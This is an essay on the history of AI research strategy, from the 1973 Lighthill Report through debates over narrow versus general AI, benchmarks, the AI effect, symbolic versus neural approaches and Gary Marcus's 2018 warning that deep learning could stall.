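In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more requests to support AI. McCarthy explains in his review of the resulting report that the council wanted help deciding which to grant. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field. Lighthill, who said he was new to AI, spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

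Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and human psychology. Category B was supposed to connect the two. He called it "Building Robots", but it included any system that imitated general human abilities, such as using language or solving everyday problems, without doing a useful job.

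Lighthill found respectable progress in advanced automation (A) and in computer-based research on the central nervous system (C), but very little in the robot-building meant to bridge them (B). In all three, the more general the work, the more it had disappointed. DENDRAL, one of the best programs, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and did well because its designers had studied those measurements in great detail. Chess programs played like good club players, mainly because people had specified which features of a position mattered. Lighthill concluded that the evidence was "to some extent encouraging" about highly specialised programs and "wholly discouraging" about general-purpose ones. He expected AI to break up within 25 years, with each part joining the field that used it.

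Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied that B should stand for basic research, and that it had its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share. He also doubted that A and C could flourish without it. If Sutherland was right, cutting B would eventually hurt the narrow work too.

Lighthill was not a neutral judge. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report beforehand. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the steer was quite strong, and the council seems to have been worried about costs.

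Lighthill's forecasts were still better than those of many AI researchers. Some had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He thought the goal was as remote as ever, and reported a general view that highly general learning systems were unrealistic before the end of the century. That view proved correct. He was less successful at judging which problems were hopeless. He wrote that reading handwriting by machine appeared "completely out of reach", and he saw little future for machine translation, though research on it later produced the basic design of language models.

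Being right about the date does not settle whether Britain should have funded basic research. Research that takes forty years to produce useful results needs funding even while it looks discouraging. But funders in 1973 had no way to tell which discouraging work would eventually succeed.

An overview published with the online copy of the report blames it for a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. When the council returned to the subject in 1982, it funded a narrow form of AI, "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which relied on stored expert knowledge.

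The report can't have been the only cause of the change, because the same thing happened in countries where Lighthill had no authority. Matjaž Gams, an editor of the Informatica issue, describes deep cuts to AI funding worldwide between about 1965 and 1975. Researchers then chose more modest aims, and sometimes did better than they had expected. Alpcan and colleagues want the field to pursue AGI, but they still call these lower ambitions sensible, since nobody knew how to reach general intelligence.

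### Customers and benchmarks

Commercial buyers also wanted narrow systems, specialised for engineering, medicine and finance. Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh and disputed Lighthill's conclusions, asked in the Informatica issue who would have bought a general-purpose artificial intelligence when general-purpose natural intelligences "can be found in abundance on any street corner". He compared a team that insisted on full generality to the Wright brothers insisting that their first machine do everything a bird can do.

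The remark about street corners is less convincing than it sounds, because employers pay the people on those corners. A machine that could do most of their jobs, as in Nilsson's employment test, would have had plenty of customers. But customers would not wait decades for it when a narrow system could be useful within a year or two. The comparison with the Wright brothers gives a good reason to start with a limited machine, but it doesn't show which one.

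Scientific standards also encouraged narrow work. *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, quotes a leading textbook on how AI became more scientific, as researchers came to prefer building on existing theories, supporting their claims with theorems or experiments, and showing real applications. Wang and colleagues, themselves AGI researchers, argue that the field gave up its original subject in the process and settled for "manageable" goals.

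Shared benchmarks, such as the TREC question answering contests, were an important part of these standards. After so many failed forecasts, it was reasonable to ask for evidence that outsiders could check. With a benchmark, two groups can agree on whose program is better even if they disagree about everything else. But someone whose idea needed ten years to overtake existing methods might have nothing impressive to report for the first nine, so a graduate student could hardly risk working on it.

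Gary Marcus adds in *Deep Learning* (2018) that contests favour self-contained problems, for which the organisers supply all the data. Nobody supplies all the data for deciding what to study at university, or for freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. Marcus grants that the contests brought great progress in recognising speech and images.

Benchmarks can also reward the wrong skill. Marcus cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on 16 programs trained on SQuAD, a benchmark that tests whether programs can find answers in short passages. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage. A passage about the quarterback John Elway's Super Bowl win, for instance, gained a sentence about an invented quarterback in an invented game. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Some of the effort to raise SQuAD scores had evidently produced programs good at matching words. This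 is a real drawback of research by benchmark, but it has to be weighed against what the field learned from the same tests, including which designs were worth developing.

### The AI effect

Narrow research often gets little credit even when it succeeds, because people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this "AI effect" as a recurring pattern in the field. Alpcan and colleagues repeat a joke among researchers that people working on AGI lose interest in a problem once somebody has solved it.

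The effect can make a productive field look like a failure. Suppose people list ten tasks that require intelligence, and researchers automate six of them over thirty years. If everyone then decides those six required only computation, four tasks remain on the list, and AI has done none of them. Critics who judge the field by those four will conclude that thirty years of narrow research achieved nothing.

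People may demote a task because a machine's method looks less impressive once they understand it. But they may also demote it because they have learned more about what the task requires. It was reasonable to suspect that chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Michie defended this kind of demotion, and thought that anyone who had equated intelligence with winning at chess had only themselves to blame. Turing had looked for intelligence in conversation rather than in problem solving, and the chess programs of 1995 could beat masters but couldn't write a useful commentary on their own games.

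Wang and colleagues think the usual account of the AI effect explains away the uncomfortable fact that even laypeople notice a real difference between these programs and human thought. The programs apply a fixed procedure to each problem, whereas a person's way of solving a problem depends on experience and context and may never be exactly the same twice.

Language models don't fit this explanation well. They too run on fixed procedures, at least in their arithmetic, but many people have been willing to call them generally intelligent. Breadth may therefore matter more than repeatability. People could easily decide that chess didn't require intelligence because Deep Blue could do nothing else, but it is harder to dismiss a system that does thousands of things.

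Research on a task can help people build general intelligence even if the task itself doesn't require it. Translation didn't require it, since networks that could do nothing else became good at translating, but research on translation produced the transformer. People often stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once machines can do it, which is known as the AI effect. Even when they are right about the task, they may wrongly conclude that research on it didn't contribute to general intelligence.

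### The AGI community and its record

In 1995 Goertzel complained in the Informatica issue that AI had been "taken over by the specialized study of technical sub-problems". Few researchers were trying to build a thinking machine. Goertzel proposed programs that would develop a "self", a changing model of themselves and their world, but thought a serious attempt would have to wait for much larger computers.

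According to Wang, calls for general-purpose systems became common again between about 2004 and 2007. About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. They and others started a regular conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, because mainstream AI did not share their view that intelligence should be studied as a whole. They have never agreed on a single goal or method.

If narrow research drew effort away from something better, projects with general aims should have produced useful results with the effort they did receive. Two large ones came before the AGI community. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 1980s, using computers designed for logical reasoning. Gams reports that it produced dozens of working systems, some of which beat commercial products at specific tasks. But ordinary personal computers were useful for more things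 and improved faster.

The other project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984. Its staff typed in common-sense knowledge, one statement at a time, so that programs would no longer be brittle. By 1995 they had entered about a million statements, and Lenat had estimated that at least ten million would be needed. He had also predicted that the system would start learning by itself around 1994. Gams saw no sign of this, though the project was still unfinished.

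Michie blamed both failures partly on too little learning. Turing had estimated in 1950 that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could imitate an adult in conversation, even if they wasted no work. He suggested instead building a machine that could be taught like a child. A general aim doesn't guarantee a general method. Cyc's aim was fully general, but people did most of the work of adapting it, just as they did for narrow systems.

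The later AGI projects have also achieved little. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, cannot run on any computer. Hutter's modified version can in principle run, but it is far too slow to be practical. ACT-R, a long-running model of human thought, is closer to practical use. But according to Wang's summary of the project, researchers write a separate ACT-R model for each task and add assumptions about that task. This is narrow by Goertzel's test, although ACT-R is mainly meant to explain human psychology and should be judged mostly on that.

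This is limited evidence that general research would not have made better use of the money. As late as 2017, Alpcan and colleagues wrote that only "a small set of idealists" kept the dream of AGI alive. A few dozen people with little funding might fail to find a good route even if one existed. A lack of resources doesn't excuse the Fifth Generation project or Cyc, since both had substantial support.

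Wang's list of representative AGI projects also includes ChatGPT, to represent language models as a group. It leaves out Watson and AlphaGo because neither was clearly oriented to AGI. By this classification, the most successful AGI project used methods from narrow research, and its builders were aiming for general intelligence. This counts against both the view that narrow work was a waste and the view that the AGI community's ambition was pointless.

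### When symbols crowded out neural networks

The best example of one kind of AI research crowding out another is from the 1960s. As Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tell it in the Informatica issue, two approaches were promising. Simon, Minsky and others wrote programs that manipulated symbols, while Frank Rosenblatt and others trained neural networks. Both groups had solved easy problems and made exaggerated promises. Minsky and Papert, whose laboratory competed with the neural network projects for support, then attacked neural networks in their book on perceptrons.

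By 1970 the symbolic researchers controlled the money, the journals and the graduate programmes. Only a few people kept working on neural networks, and one of them, the psychologist James Anderson, had to rely on other researchers' grants. The field had almost abandoned the approach that later succeeded, as today's general models are neural networks.

This supports the idea that a dominant approach can hold back a better one, but the dominant approach here did not have narrow aims, since the symbolic researchers thought they had found the basis of all intelligence. If anything, the network researchers had more modest aims, as they were struggling to get networks to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

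It is also unclear how much time the field lost. With more money, somebody might have found a practical way to train multilayer networks years earlier. But Marcus notes that deep learning, the use of such networks, first became truly practical around 2012, partly because computers had become powerful enough and data plentiful enough. Extra funding in 1970 could not have provided that computing power or data.

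### Marcus's warning about a local minimum

By 2018 deep learning was dominant, and Marcus feared that the field would "get trapped in a local minimum". He worried that researchers were collecting easy gains from a limited class of models and neglecting riskier ideas that might lead further. The phrase comes from the mathematics of training networks. Someone who looks for the lowest point in a landscape by always walking downhill may get stuck in a small hollow, where every step leads up, even if there is a deeper valley beyond it. Others make the same complaint using the term "local optimum", where the walker is looking for the highest point.

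Marcus's main reason was that neural networks did badly on cases unlike their training data. In a 1997 experiment, he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks learned to repeat those and some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number, producing 14 when given 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had apparently learned to end every answer in 0. Marcus thought modern networks still had this problem and would need to be supplemented with other methods.

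Along with the warning, Marcus wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that he knew of nobody who had tried using it on them. He also wrote that it had no mechanism for learning a new concept from a verbal definition. Two years later, GPT-3 could take on new tasks from an instruction or a few examples. Marcus had hoped that AI would one day contribute to scientific discovery, if the field could first avoid getting stuck. By 2026, language models were settling famous mathematical conjectures.

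The warning, then, was wrong as a prediction about deep learning. Researchers kept working in roughly the same direction and kept making progress, which they couldn't have done if the approach had reached its limit. Some of the complaints have held up better. Marcus wrote that these systems' answers often couldn't be fully trusted, and several leading models still guess about half the time when they don't know a fact.

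Marcus was describing a fear, and the field did change course in one important respect. Most of the systems he criticised learned to sort examples that people had labelled, whereas language models learn mainly from unlabelled text. Learning without labels was the first of four new directions Marcus suggested, although he doubted it would be enough. Language models also partly avoided the problem with odd numbers without solving it, since fewer questions fall outside the training data if those data include nearly everything people write about.

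Continued progress shows that the field was not stuck, but it doesn't rule out a better approach. Perhaps a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning would have got further by now with the same money, but nobody can check this because it never received that much funding.

### The complaint reversed

Critics used to say that narrow research left too little room for work on general intelligence, but some now say that general language models leave too little room for other research. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "Homogeneity kills research". They accept that researchers benefit from concentrating on one kind of model because they can share tools and benchmarks. But they argue that the field then searches a smaller range of ideas and may settle on a local optimum. One of their reasons is that errors build up when a model produces its answer one piece at a time. The same argument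 led Goertzel to underestimate what such models could do.

They don't measure how uniform the field is or show that uniformity has slowed it down. Joel Klinger and two colleagues at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, did try to measure uniformity in 2020, by analysing the topics of AI papers posted online. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential. This supports part of the complaint, but the study predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how language models have affected the field since.

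Goldfeder and colleagues also favour a particular alternative, systems that learn an internal model of the world and predict abstract features of what will happen next. LeCun, one of the four, has long promoted this approach. People whose approach is out of favour have often thought the field too uniform, though that doesn't make these four wrong.

The history of neural networks supports their view better than anything in their paper does. A few researchers kept an unfashionable approach alive for decades, so it was available when computers became powerful enough for it. Keeping several minority approaches going costs little compared with training one large model, so it is worthwhile even if most of them fail. This is an argument for spending a small share of the money on them, but it doesn't show that the field was wrong to spend most of it on the approach that was working.

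### What researchers expected

A 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Later progress has removed some of the reasons for that answer, such as that language models couldn't do original mathematics or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But the survey question wasn't about these abilities, and people who define AGI more strictly could still give the same answer. Besides scaling models, developers made this progress by training them to reason by trial and error and giving them tools, and respondents might disagree about whether that counts as a "current approach".

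The result does not by itself show that the money was going to the wrong place. Most of it went to an approach that most respondents expected to fall short, but they may have thought no other approach was more promising. Someone who gave scaling a one in five chance, and every alternative one in fifty, would have answered "unlikely" and still been right to put most of the money into scaling.
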